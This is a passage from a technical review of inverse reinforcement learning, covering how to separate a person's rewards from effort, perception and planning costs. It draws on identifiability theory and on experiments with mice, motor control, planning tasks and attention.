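When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three splits above need only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible.

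We can similarly reverse the sign of the reward function in the true split and add a step to the planner that reverses it back. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols. A preference for simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that also counting the program's running time would not rule out the three splits.

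They also argue that any split people would find sensible is much more complex than these three, since it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible split would have to separate this effect from people's real taste for chocolate and wine.

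This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. A sensible split may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. It contains information that the policy lacks, but extra information doesn't always make a description longer. The laws of physics cover experiments that nobody has run, yet they are much shorter than a list of all past measurements. If the brain represents goals and plans for them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do so too.

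This objection does not apply to the reversed split, which is about as simple as the true one. We can rule out the reversed split with the modest assumption that people generally get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, but that assumption is not enough to separate reward from effort.

### Three readings of a worker who stays seated

Suppose the office worker drinks coffee when there is a cup on the desk, but does not fetch one from the kitchen. The table gives three explanations and what each implies for a helper.

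| Explanation | Value if the worker is persuaded to fetch it | Value if a helper brings it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the kitchen's coffee (worth −2) but likes other coffee (worth 10) | −2 | −2 |
| Likes all coffee (worth 10) but finds the walk costly (12) | −2 | 10 |
| Likes all coffee (worth 10) and would not mind the walk, but wrongly expects to mind it (12) | 10 | 10 |

In the first two rows, the planner maximises the reward, and the reward functions differ. In the third, the aversion to walking is an error in the planner. A helper that encourages the worker to get up does harm in the first two cases and good in the third.

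If we bring the worker a cup from the kitchen and they accept it, that doesn't rule out the first explanation, because someone who dislikes that coffee might still accept it out of politeness. This only requires a different planner. We can make any of the three explanations fit the result of any test by changing the planner in this way. The planner may become implausible, but judging that requires an assumption about how people plan.

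A helper does not always need to know which explanation is right. If it can rule out the first, it can bring the coffee without knowing whether the effort of the walk is real or imagined.

### Where the missing assumptions come from

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that were not learned from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions specify what counts as acting reasonably.

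Psychology can supply some of them. The experiments with children and infants suggest that people expect others to weigh rewards against effort, and a learner can start from the same expectation. Speech is another source. If the worker says "I'd love a coffee, but my ankle hurts", the second explanation becomes much more likely, provided the learner assumes people usually mean what they say. Physical measurements can show how swollen the ankle is or how much energy the walk takes, but not the effort weight λ.

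Looking at how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet here they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above 50% or when it is below. This works only if we know what the quantities inside the program stand for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

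A more practical approach is to study the planner on tasks with known rewards. Reddy, Dragan and Levine did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) for people who are wrong about what their actions do. For example, someone who thinks a staircase is longer than it is will seem lazier than they are. Reddy and colleagues first inferred such beliefs from behaviour on tasks with known rewards, then used them to infer unknown rewards on other tasks.

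With one known task, a person's beliefs remain ambiguous, because someone who thought every action led straight to the goal might do anything. Using several tasks with different goals rules out that explanation. In a simulated grid world, the method recovered rewards from the behaviour of misguided users, while a standard learner that assumed correct beliefs failed to. In a study with 12 people who had to land a simulated spacecraft, the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did.

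A learner could estimate λ in the same way, by observing how people work for known payments, provided that people mind effort just as much when they pursue other rewards.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Even with the right planner, some ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much, for a demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann rule and takes future noise and effort of choosing into account. The learner knows β, the discount factor γ, the environment and the demonstrator's whole policy π. The reward functions that fit are exactly those of the form

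R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) over the next states),

where v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v, the demonstrator's expected total value from state s onwards, including the cost of choosing, turns out to be v(s). The policy contains no information about v.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k unknown numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state. Changing v is the same as the potential-based shaping in the first section, which added a bonus for entering the hall and took it back later.

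Because of this freedom, an action that is an effort under one reward function can be a pleasure under another. Suppose a walker is at the bottom or top of a hill and every minute either stays or moves to the other place. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the following two reward functions lead to identical behaviour.

| Action | Likes the view | Likes the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the bottom | 0 | 0 |
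| Climb | −3 | 6 |
| Stay at the top | 1 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | −10 |

The first walker finds the climb tiring but enjoys being at the top. The second enjoys climbing, doesn't care about being at the top and hates going down. To get from the first column to the second, we lower v by 10 at the top. This subtracts 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 from staying there and 10 from descending, and adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to climbing.

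Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit for choices that depart from a default policy at a cost. If the new policy is exactly what Bayes' rule would give after a piece of evidence, we can infer from it how attractive the options in each situation are relative to each other, but not how good the situation itself is.

### A second environment

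Most of the ambiguity disappears if the learner can observe behaviour under the same reward function in different conditions. The table shows how often each walker at the bottom would climb in a given minute.

| Conditions | Likes the view | Likes the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Original hill, γ = 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| More impatient walker, γ = 0.5 | 12% | 95% |
| Blocked path, so that climbing leads back to the bottom | 5% | over 99% |
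| Last minute of the walk | 5% | over 99% |

Impatience makes a walker who likes the view less willing to climb, because the view comes later. It makes a walker who likes the climb less worried about the descent.

Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to a constant that is the same for all states and actions and never affects behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments are different enough. The linear equations that connect the two policies have 2n unknowns, the n values of v in each environment. These equations must have rank 2n − 1, which leaves only the freedom to add a constant to the reward.

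The last row of the table shows that a deadline can also be enough. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less, as it does for a more impatient walker. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studied this case for environments where each action has only one possible outcome. The demonstrator's choices between whole routes then reveal the total reward of each route, up to a constant. To recover the reward of each action, the learner needs enough different routes to solve for them all.

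If every action can eventually follow every other, a learner can tell reward and effort apart given a long enough deadline, unless the lengths of all round trips share a factor greater than 1. For example, if every round trip takes an even number of steps, a bonus on every odd step and an equal penalty on every even step cancel out, so the learner cannot detect them. Letting the demonstrator stay put in even one state prevents this problem. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who study mice in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying still.

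The proof assumes that an action always has the same outcome in a given situation. If every action led to a random place, we could not tell from a mouse's movements which places it liked. Cao and colleagues extend the deadline result to some environments with random outcomes, as long as the effects of the demonstrator's actions are varied enough.

All of these results require the reward function to stay the same, so they do not cover a walker who tires during the day. If the reward function can change at every step, each step adds another n unknowns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) chooses among the many solutions by assuming that the reward function changes as rarely as possible. Its algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then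 starting a new period. The paper proves that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. It proposes a second assumption, that a few unknown features account for all the reward functions.

A preference for simplicity does help here, because Shehab and colleagues already hold the planner fixed. But it can still mislead, because an explanation with a single change suits a worker who sprains an ankle at noon but not one who tires gradually.

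### Varying the effort in an experiment

To separate reward from effort, an experimenter can vary the effort and keep the reward fixed, as when the far box moved closer. Suppose a mouse can eat plain pellets beside it or climb a barrier to reach cheese. Let r be the extra reward of the cheese and h the height of the barrier in centimetres. Under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the cheese is

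β × (r − λh).

If the mouse chooses the cheese 88% of the time at 1 cm and 50% at 3 cm, the log-odds are 2 and 0. They fall by 1 per centimetre, so βλ = 1. Without a barrier they would be 3, so βr = 3. Dividing gives r/λ = 3, which means the cheese is worth 3 cm of climbing to the mouse. This ratio does not depend on β, so the experimenter can calculate it without knowing how reliably the mouse chooses.

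The barrier heights should be far apart. With 100 choices at each height, the standard error of the slope is about 0.18. If the barriers were 1 and 1.2 cm high, it would be about 2.1, twice as large as the slope. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that two nearly identical environments may identify the reward in theory, but small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

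Keeping the reward fixed requires care, because a mouse that has just eaten wants cheese less and one that has climbed all morning is tired. Presenting the barrier heights in random order keeps these changes from correlating with height. Adding a third height makes it possible to test whether the cost grows in proportion to height.

The experiment cannot show why the mouse avoids high barriers. Climbing might be tiring, or the mouse might wrongly believe it will fall. The log-odds would be the same in either case, so λ includes both effects.

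### Which errors are harmless

The identifiability results assume a correct model of the demonstrator. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines two standard models besides the Boltzmann rule. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. The maximum-causal-entropy model, which also allows for the cost of future choices, tolerates some error, but less than the Boltzmann rule. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under the maximum-causal-entropy model, the only error that still lets a learner rank all policies correctly is a wrong value for the weight on entropy, which plays the role of 1/β.

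None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. Suppose the true reward for the walker on the hill is the first one, in which climbing has an effort cost of 3, and the learner wrongly assumes that the walker cares only about the present minute (γ = 0). The walker climbs about half the time for the sake of the view, but the learner's model leaves out this later reward, so the learner infers that climbing takes almost no effort.

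In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate report that even very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

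The inferred advantage of an option is especially sensitive to how often a person picks it when the choice is almost certain. At β = 1, a change from 50% to 51% raises the inferred advantage by 0.04, while a change from 99% to 99.9% raises it by 2.3, from 4.6 to 6.9. If a person gets distracted and picks the wrong option 1% of the time, regardless of the rewards, a learner that does not model this will infer an advantage of 4.6 even if the true advantage is 20.

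### Confident and wrong

The width of a Bayesian learner's posterior over rewards measures uncertainty on the assumption that the learner's model is correct. If the model is wrong, the posterior can be narrow even when the learner's conclusions are unreliable.

Suppose a pensioner gets regular invitations to free concerts. Being at a concert is worth 1 unit more than staying at home, but the effort of getting there subtracts 2.5. With β = 1, the pensioner goes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%. One learner ignores effort. Another has a prior over the effort cost with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Both have an uninformative prior over the value of the concerts. The table shows their typical estimates of that value, with standard deviations.

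| Invitations observed | Learner that ignores effort | Learner that is unsure of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1.5 ± 0.52 | 0.5 ± 1.13 |
| 100 | −1.5 ± 0.26 | 0.5 ± 1.03 |
| 400 | −1.5 ± 0.13 | 0.5 ± 1.01 |

The choices depend only on the value of the concert minus the effort, and this difference is −1.5. Both learners estimate it more and more precisely. The first treats the difference as the value of the concert, so after 400 invitations its estimate is 19 standard deviations from the true value. The second adds its uncertain estimate of the effort to the difference, so the standard deviation of its estimate of the value never falls below 1.

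The first learner correctly predicts that the pensioner will attend 18% of the time, so checking that prediction would not expose its error. Offering a taxi would expose it, because if the taxi removed all the effort, attendance would rise to 73% while the first learner would still predict 18%.

If the first learner had ignored the pensioner's behaviour and guessed that the pensioner was indifferent to concerts, it would have been wrong by 1 instead of 2.5. Chan, Critch and Dragan report a similar effect in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). When a learner treated systematically irrational people as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its prior.

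They also found that a learner with the right model can infer more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, one option might be better for a person than another by either 1 or 3 units. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart. At β = 1, a noisy chooser takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. If the noisy chooser takes it 15 times out of 20, the odds of the first case over the second rise by a factor of about 110.

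Effort can help in the same way. A tireless person would fetch the better of two things at any distance, so the learner would find out only which one they prefer. If the person dislikes walking, the learner can also infer how strong the preference is from how far they will go for the better thing.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what a person could have done. Suppose an employee takes the stairs on ten days in a row. The learner starts by considering it equally likely that the employee enjoys the stairs, making them worth 2 units more than the lift, or dislikes them, making them worth 2 units less. With β = 1, the employee would take the stairs 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. Each day multiplies the odds in favour of enjoyment by 7.4, so after ten days they are about 490 million to one.

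But if the lift was out of order, the employee had no choice, so the ten days are not evidence of anything. If the learner allows even a 5% chance that the lift was out of order throughout, the odds after ten days are only about 6 to 1.

An unavailable option has the same effect on behaviour as one that takes unlimited effort. Some options are nominally available but unusable for some people, such as a lift with controls that a wheelchair user cannot reach. An observer may wrongly treat such an option as available, or may overlook an option that a person does have. For example, an employee who never goes to the kitchen may have a flask of coffee under the desk.

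### Information missing from the record

Even when the learner is given a person's options, its data may leave out information the person used to choose between them. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the hospital's data leave out blood pressure. A standard learner therefore infers that B is the better treatment and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

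Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' choices to be nearly optimal. Their method first fits an ordinary reward function to the recorded data and holds it fixed. It then adjusts the reward separately for each patient, lets the adjustment differ between regions of the data, and penalises large adjustments. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

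They first tested the method on simulated journeys in which a hidden variable determined whether the traveller turned left or right. With one hidden variable, the average adjustment was 1.2 for a single turn and 1.1 when the same variable controlled two turns. When each of the two turns had its own variable, the average rose to 2.7. The measure therefore followed the amount of hidden information more closely than the number of decisions.

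They then removed information from a cancer simulator and from real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. In the table, accuracy is the share of treatment decisions each model matched.

| Information available | Accuracy, standard method | Accuracy with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one variable | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measures | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
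| Cancer: time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew when useful information was missing and hardly changed when the learner gained only weak predictors. The higher accuracy is less informative because, in the intensive-care data, the method can use up to 120 adjustable numbers for each hospital stay, so it should fit the decisions better even if its explanation is wrong.

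The method also assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal. Benac and colleagues recommend it to people who trust the doctors more than the data, but it cannot test whether that trust is justified. If a ward was short of staff and doctors avoided treatments that needed constant attention, the method would attribute this to missing information about the patients. Recording how busy the ward was would let a learner separate the doctors' workload from their view of what each patient needed.

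## Measuring the cost of planning, perceiving and moving

In most of the work so far, the reward was unknown and effort made it harder to infer. Researchers can also set the reward themselves, by paying people for points or telling them which target to hit, and use the behaviour to estimate the cost of effort.

We can measure the cost of effort in the units of a known reward. Suppose people can climb a flight of stairs and receive 1 euro, or stay where they are and receive nothing. If they climb half the time, climbing costs them 1 euro. This assumes that they care only about the money and the climb, and that they aren't choosing at random.

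### Planning as a series of look-ups

Planning is harder to observe than climbing, so *Measuring the costs of planning* (Felso, Jain and Lieder, 2020) applies Bayesian IRL to the information people choose to look up before they act. It extends a planning model from *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2018) and reports that a higher cost of considering future outcomes may be associated with both present bias (the neglect of long-term consequences) and acting without planning. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) describes a later version with more kinds of cost and much more testing.

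Participants guide a spider through a web in three steps, from the centre to the edge. Every location on the web hides a gain or loss of game money. The first step is worth ±2 or ±4, the second ±4 or ±8, and the last ±24 or ±48. Before the spider moves, participants can click on any location to reveal its value, for a fee of 1. The clicks record which outcomes a person considered and in what order.

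Felso models the clicking as an MDP of its own. A state is what the person knows so far, an action is either a click or the decision to stop, and the reward for stopping is the expected value of the best path. A click has up to five subjective costs, each with its own weight:

- **Depth:** 1, 2 or 3, for the step at which the spider would reach the location.
- **Effort:** the same for every click.
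- **Distance:** how far the cursor has to travel.
- **Non-forward search:** applies if the location just before this one is still hidden.
- **Non-backward search:** applies if the locations just after this one are still hidden.

The person chooses among clicks by the Boltzmann rule. The model calculates the value of each click as if the person will stop looking immediately afterwards, which keeps the calculation short.

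We can do this calculation by hand for the first click, when every path is worth 0 on average. If the click reveals a gain, the person takes that path, and if it reveals a loss, they take another. Revealing a last-step location is therefore worth (24 + 48)/4 = 18, and revealing a first-step location is worth (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5. The table subtracts the fee and a depth cost from these values. The last column gives the odds of clicking a particular near location rather than a particular far one at β = 0.1.

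| Depth weight | Net value of looking far | Net value of looking near | Odds of near over far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2 | −4.5 | 0.52 |
| 8 | −7 | −7.5 | 0.95 |

Stopping has a net value of 0. A person who always made the best choice would look far first if the depth weight was below about 5.7 and would not look at all if it was above that, so they would never start with a near location. In this task, a cost of looking ahead can therefore explain a failure to plan by itself, but explaining a focus on the near future also requires noisy choices.

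The payments, the fee and the map are known, so only the cost weights and β remain to be estimated. Felso assumes that participants have learned what kinds of value each step can hold and settled on a strategy, and therefore uses only the last 20 of 40 rounds. The prior gives equal probability to 31,104 combinations of six possible values for each weight and four for β, so the posterior probability of each combination is proportional to the likelihood of the person's clicks under it.

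### What the planning costs explain

When data from all 122 participants were taken together, the model with all five costs did better than 32 alternatives on a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. But when Felso compared the models person by person, simpler ones usually won. A model with only the distance cost was best for about 19% of participants, more than any other model, while the five-cost model was best for almost nobody.

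The last-step locations are both deep in the plan and far away on the screen, so a person who ignores them may seem short-sighted either because they find it hard to think ahead or because they don't want to move the mouse. Felso suggests drawing the web so that depth and cursor distance are no longer correlated.

People may also ignore later outcomes because they care less about them. When Felso added a discount rate and risk aversion to the model, it scored better on the same criterion, but its predictions did not match participants' behaviour. Felso therefore kept the cost model, though the comparison leaves some doubt about whether cost or preference explains why people ignore later outcomes.

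To check whether the method can recover the costs, Felso simulated 122 people with realistic weights and then estimated those weights from their clicks. The rank correlation between true and estimated values was 0.54 for effort, 0.77 for depth and 0.88 for distance. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were wide, typically spanning up to 3 units for depth and about 8 for non-backward search on a scale from 0 to 10.

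Felso then imposed costs on 335 real people by making them wait after each click. The wait had a fixed part of 2, 5 or 10 seconds and a part that grew with depth, by 0, 2, 5 or 10 seconds per step. In the most extreme condition, people waited 40 seconds after a last-step click. Participants also played some rounds without waits as a baseline.

The estimated depth cost rose from 1.07 to 1.61 and the estimated effort cost from 1.78 to 4.01, but it was much harder to tell which wait each person had been given. From a person's estimates, Felso could predict whether their imposed depth cost was high or low with 70% accuracy. For the effort cost, the accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. Felso et al. (2022), who used an earlier model with only these two costs, also reported success only for the depth cost.

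The failure for effort may not be due to a flaw in the method. The waits cut the average number of clicks from 3.6 to 1.7, but people with longer fixed waits did not click noticeably less than those with shorter ones. A ten-second wait may also bother some people much more than others. The experiment therefore tests both whether waiting translates into a subjective cost in the expected way and whether the method can find that cost.

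It is also unclear whether the weights reflect the person or the task. In a study of 710 people, the weights did not help predict answers to questionnaires about planning, life satisfaction or psychiatric symptoms beyond what age, gender and IQ predicted. A fixed mental cost should not depend on where the money is, but the average weight on non-backward search was 4.3 when the large sums were at the edge of the web and 1.2 in another group for whom they were near the centre. Working backwards from the edge is a good strategy only when the large sums are there.

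### The cost of a movement

Movement scientists can usually describe the task precisely, because they choose the target and know a lot about how the arm works. They also know that larger muscle commands produce more variable movements. This variability resembles an effort cost, because both are reasons to move gently.

A single push shows the problem. Suppose a person has to move a puck by 1 unit, a push of size u moves it by u on average, and the standard deviation of the result is c × u. If missing the target costs the squared error and effort costs r × u², the expected total cost is

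(1 − u)² + c²u² + ru².

The best push is u = 1 / (1 + c² + r). A person with c = 0.3 and r = 0.16 pushes with u = 0.8 and tends to fall short. From the average push, an observer can infer only the sum c² + r, which is 0.25. If the observer also estimates c from the spread of the person's pushes, they can subtract c² = 0.09 and recover r = 0.16. Ignoring the variability would mean attributing the full 0.25 to effort, which overestimates r by more than half.

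*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) extended this reasoning to whole movements. In its model, the arm's state follows linear equations, and the person minimises quadratic penalties, as in Kalman's problem. Muscle noise grows with the command, and sensory noise grows with the signal. Schultheis and colleagues treat the equations and the noise as known, and estimate only the penalties on effort and outcome.

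The person acts on a belief about where their arm is, which the experimenter cannot see. The method therefore keeps track of a probability distribution over that belief. At each moment, it does the following:

1. It predicts the next position of the arm and the person's next belief, using the best control law for a candidate set of penalties.
2. It compares the predicted position with the observed one, which gives the likelihood of that moment's movement.
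3. It updates the distribution over the person's belief and moves on to the next moment.

Multiplying the probabilities for all moments gives the likelihood of the movement, and the method searches for the penalties that maximize it. It returns a single best estimate instead of a posterior, though Schultheis and colleagues note that a Bayesian method could use the same likelihood. All the variation in the model comes from the body and the senses, not from a Boltzmann rule.

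In simulated reaching movements, the typical error in the estimated penalties was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. The error was 1.766 for a version that ignored how noise depends on the signal, and 0.702 for one that used constant noise of the right average size. Schultheis and colleagues also fitted recordings of a monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the fitted penalties looked much like the real ones, but the fitted penalties can't be checked against the monkey's true ones, which are unknown.

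### Separating costs from uncertainty

The noise is not always known in advance. In 2023, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, estimated it together with the costs, for systems that need not be linear. For a two-jointed arm, the cost is

(squared distance from the target at the end) + c_v × (squared final speed) + c_a × (sum of squared commands).

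The first term has a weight of 1, which sets the scale for the other two. Obermayer and Muckler had done the reverse, fixing the effort penalty and solving for the error penalties. Straub and colleagues estimate c_v, c_a and the amounts of noise in the muscles and the senses. They take the target, the mechanics of the arm and the form of the noise as given.

They simulated 100 sets of parameters for each of four tasks, with 50 movements per set. The table gives the median relative error. The comparison method is a version of maximum-causal-entropy IRL that does not model what the person perceives.

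| Task | New method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

In another simulation, an agent has to reach a target in a partly dark room. It first goes towards the light, away from the target, and then turns back. It might like the light, or it might need to see where it is. Straub and colleagues fixed the cost of moving and estimated the agent's liking for the light along with its perceptual uncertainty. The new method correctly inferred that the agent did not care about the light for its own sake. The comparison method inferred that the agent liked being on the lit side of the room.

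A learner that ignores perception can therefore wrongly infer a preference from a search for information, much as a learner that ignores effort wrongly infers that the agent prefers the near box. However, the simulated agents planned the way the method assumes, and people may plan differently.

Prior beliefs can also affect behaviour in the same way as a cost of effort. Suppose someone throws a beanbag at targets of various distances and lands it at 80% of the distance on average. They may be saving effort, or they may expect targets to be close and combine this expectation with what they see, giving 80% of the weight to what they see. If the expectation is centred on zero, both explanations predict the same throws at every distance.

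Blurring the person's vision helps distinguish whether their throws fall short because of perception or effort. If perception is the reason, and the blur quadruples the variance of what they see, the weight they give to what they see falls from 80% to 50%, and the throws should land at half the distance. If effort is the only reason, the throws should still land at 80% of the distance.

In *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025) reanalysed five published datasets to see which costs explain such errors. Participants had thrown beanbags, produced a given force, reproduced a time interval, slid a puck to a target or cycled a given distance. The researchers used a Bayesian model to estimate each person's prior belief, perceptual noise, movement noise and cost parameters together, as well as how these vary across people. They gave the model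 the true stimulus and the form of each distribution.

Cost functions that treat overshooting and undershooting differently fit all five datasets best, and for four of them the best function included an explicit effort term. Quadratic costs were not the best fit for any dataset. In the puck-sliding task, the estimated effort was low.

Because the researchers did not vary how well people could perceive the stimulus, effort and belief are hard to separate in some of these data. The group-level estimates for force and puck sliding were particularly uncertain. Niehues and colleagues recommend new experiments with several levels of perceptual uncertainty, which would apply the blurring test.

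### Costs that change during a reach

All these models give effort the same weight throughout a movement. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) let the weights change during the movement. They used recordings of 15 people who pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures, 20 times each. The candidate costs were hand speed, energy, joint speed, joint acceleration, joint torque, change in torque, and a measure of movement that takes the arm's mass into account.

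The starting posture, the duration, the arm's dimensions and the bar's horizontal position were fixed. The model requires the person to reach the bar, so the weights show how people trade one kind of effort against another, but not how much effort reaching the bar is worth to them. Multiplying all seven weights by the same number would leave the best movement unchanged.

The estimation method is similar to maximum-entropy IRL. It compares the recorded movement with a set of alternatives and adjusts the weights to make the recorded movement more probable. It then computes the best movement for the new weights, adds it to the alternatives if it is closer to the recording, and repeats.

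Joint acceleration dominated the result. Its weight was high at the start and end of the reach and lower in the middle. The table shows how well the weights predicted the angles of the shoulder and elbow, averaged over the five postures.

| Weights | Average error |
|---|---|
| Constant (from earlier work on the same recordings) | 15.7° |
| Varying, separate for each person and posture | 9.7° |
| Varying, separate for each person | 12.5° |
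| Varying, the same for everyone | 12.5° |

Mehrdad and colleagues report that the last version reduced the error by 27%. That figure is based on an overall error of 11.17°, which seems to be a copying mistake because it is the same as their result for a single posture in the second row. The errors they list for each posture imply a reduction of about 20%.

Even so, one set of weights for everyone predicted the movements as well as a separate set for each person. It is less clear whether the improvement over constant weights shows that people's priorities change during a reach, because the method uses a new set of seven weights for every two samples. A movement with 60 samples therefore has 210 weights instead of seven. The constant weights also came from a different algorithm. A fairer test would fit constant and varying weights with the same algorithm and compare them on people whose data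 were not used for fitting.

### The cost of paying attention

Attention is even harder to observe than planning. An observer may know what was true and what a person chose, but not what the person looked at or how hard they concentrated. Matějka and McKay's theory predicts choices from a particular cost of information, while inverse rational inattention infers which costs could explain the observed choices.

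Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy took this approach in 2020, and Krishnamurthy returned to it in 2025. Their method returns a set of utilities and information costs that are consistent with the behaviour, rather than a posterior, and it does not assume a formula for the cost of information. It builds on two conditions that the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published in 2015.

Suppose an inspector checks parts, half of which are faulty. A correct decision is worth u₁ for a cheap part and u₂ for an expensive one, and a wrong decision is worth nothing. The inspector is right 70% of the time about cheap parts and 90% of the time about expensive ones, whether or not the part is faulty.

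The first condition is that the inspector makes the best use of what they have learned. If they would have done better by accepting every part they rejected, they were not maximising utility. The inspector is right more often than not here, so the condition holds for any positive u₁ and u₂.

The second condition is that the inspector could not gain by exchanging the two levels of attention. Let k be the extra cost of being 90% accurate instead of 70% accurate. More attention to cheap parts would add 0.2u₁ to the inspector's average payoff, and they chose not to pay for it. More attention to expensive parts added 0.2u₂, and they did pay. Therefore

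0.2 × u₁ ≤ k ≤ 0.2 × u₂.

If the inspector earns a bonus of 1 euro for a cheap part and 4 euros for an expensive one, and cares only about the bonus, k is between 20 and 80 cents. The observer can narrow this range by adding a part with a bonus of 2 euros. If the inspector chooses 90% accuracy for this part, k is at most 40 cents, and if they choose 70%, k is at least 40 cents.

If the observer does not know the bonuses, they can still infer from the inequalities that u₂ is at least as large as u₁, but not how large either is, because the inequalities still hold when u₁, u₂ and k are all doubled. The observer also has to exclude the solution in which all three are zero, because it fits any behaviour.

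The cost of information, k, has to stay fixed. If the inspector checks expensive parts in the morning and cheap ones when tired, k differs between them and the comparison fails. The observer also needs to know how often the inspector is right in each situation. If these frequencies are exact, every value outside the set is impossible under the model, but if they are estimated from a few dozen observations, a chance run of mistakes could rule out the true value or leave no solution.

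The method can also show that the theory is wrong. If the inspector were less accurate about expensive parts, no single cost of information would be consistent with u₂ being greater than u₁. A Bayesian learner that considers only one formula for the cost would still produce a posterior. However, assuming a formula lets the learner estimate which values within the range are more probable.

### Effort in the way people respond

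Hesitation provides some evidence about a person's thinking that can't be seen in their choices. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, August 2026) presents a model that uses both. The study analysed 400 older adults who took a screening test for cognitive impairment. In the test, they told an assessor how to move a figure through a supermarket to buy ingredients for a dish. A language model converted the transcripts into routes on a grid, and 19 of the 20 routes checked matched what the person had said.

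The reward is the same for every participant: 1 for each item on the list, −0.02 for each move, and −0.1 or −0.2 for an unnecessary purchase, with a further reward for paying at the end. The model estimates one number, β, from each participant's choices. It estimates four more from their speech, which describe how long the participant talks, how many characters they use, how often they and the assessor take turns, and how long the pauses are.

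Each of the four is relative to what is usual for the same number of moves. For speaking time, the model is

log(expected time) = a + b × log(1 + number of moves) + θ,

where a and b are the same for everyone and θ describes the person. Someone with θ = 0.69 takes about twice as long as usual to describe the same stretch of the route.

Kang and colleagues call these four numbers effort, but unlike the effort costs described so far, they are not subtracted from the reward and do not influence the choices. If a participant skips the meat counter because describing the way there is tiring, the model can only account for this by lowering their β, which means treating the choice as less reliable. Slow speech may also come from caution or habit.

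To check parameter recovery, Kang and colleagues generated artificial data on the real shopping task and varied each of the five parameters separately. Changing one parameter clearly changed its own estimate (between 0.70 and 0.97 on a standardised scale) and had almost no effect on the other estimates. Some of this separation is built in, because the log-likelihood is the sum of one term for choices and one for speech, and the estimate of β never uses the speech data.

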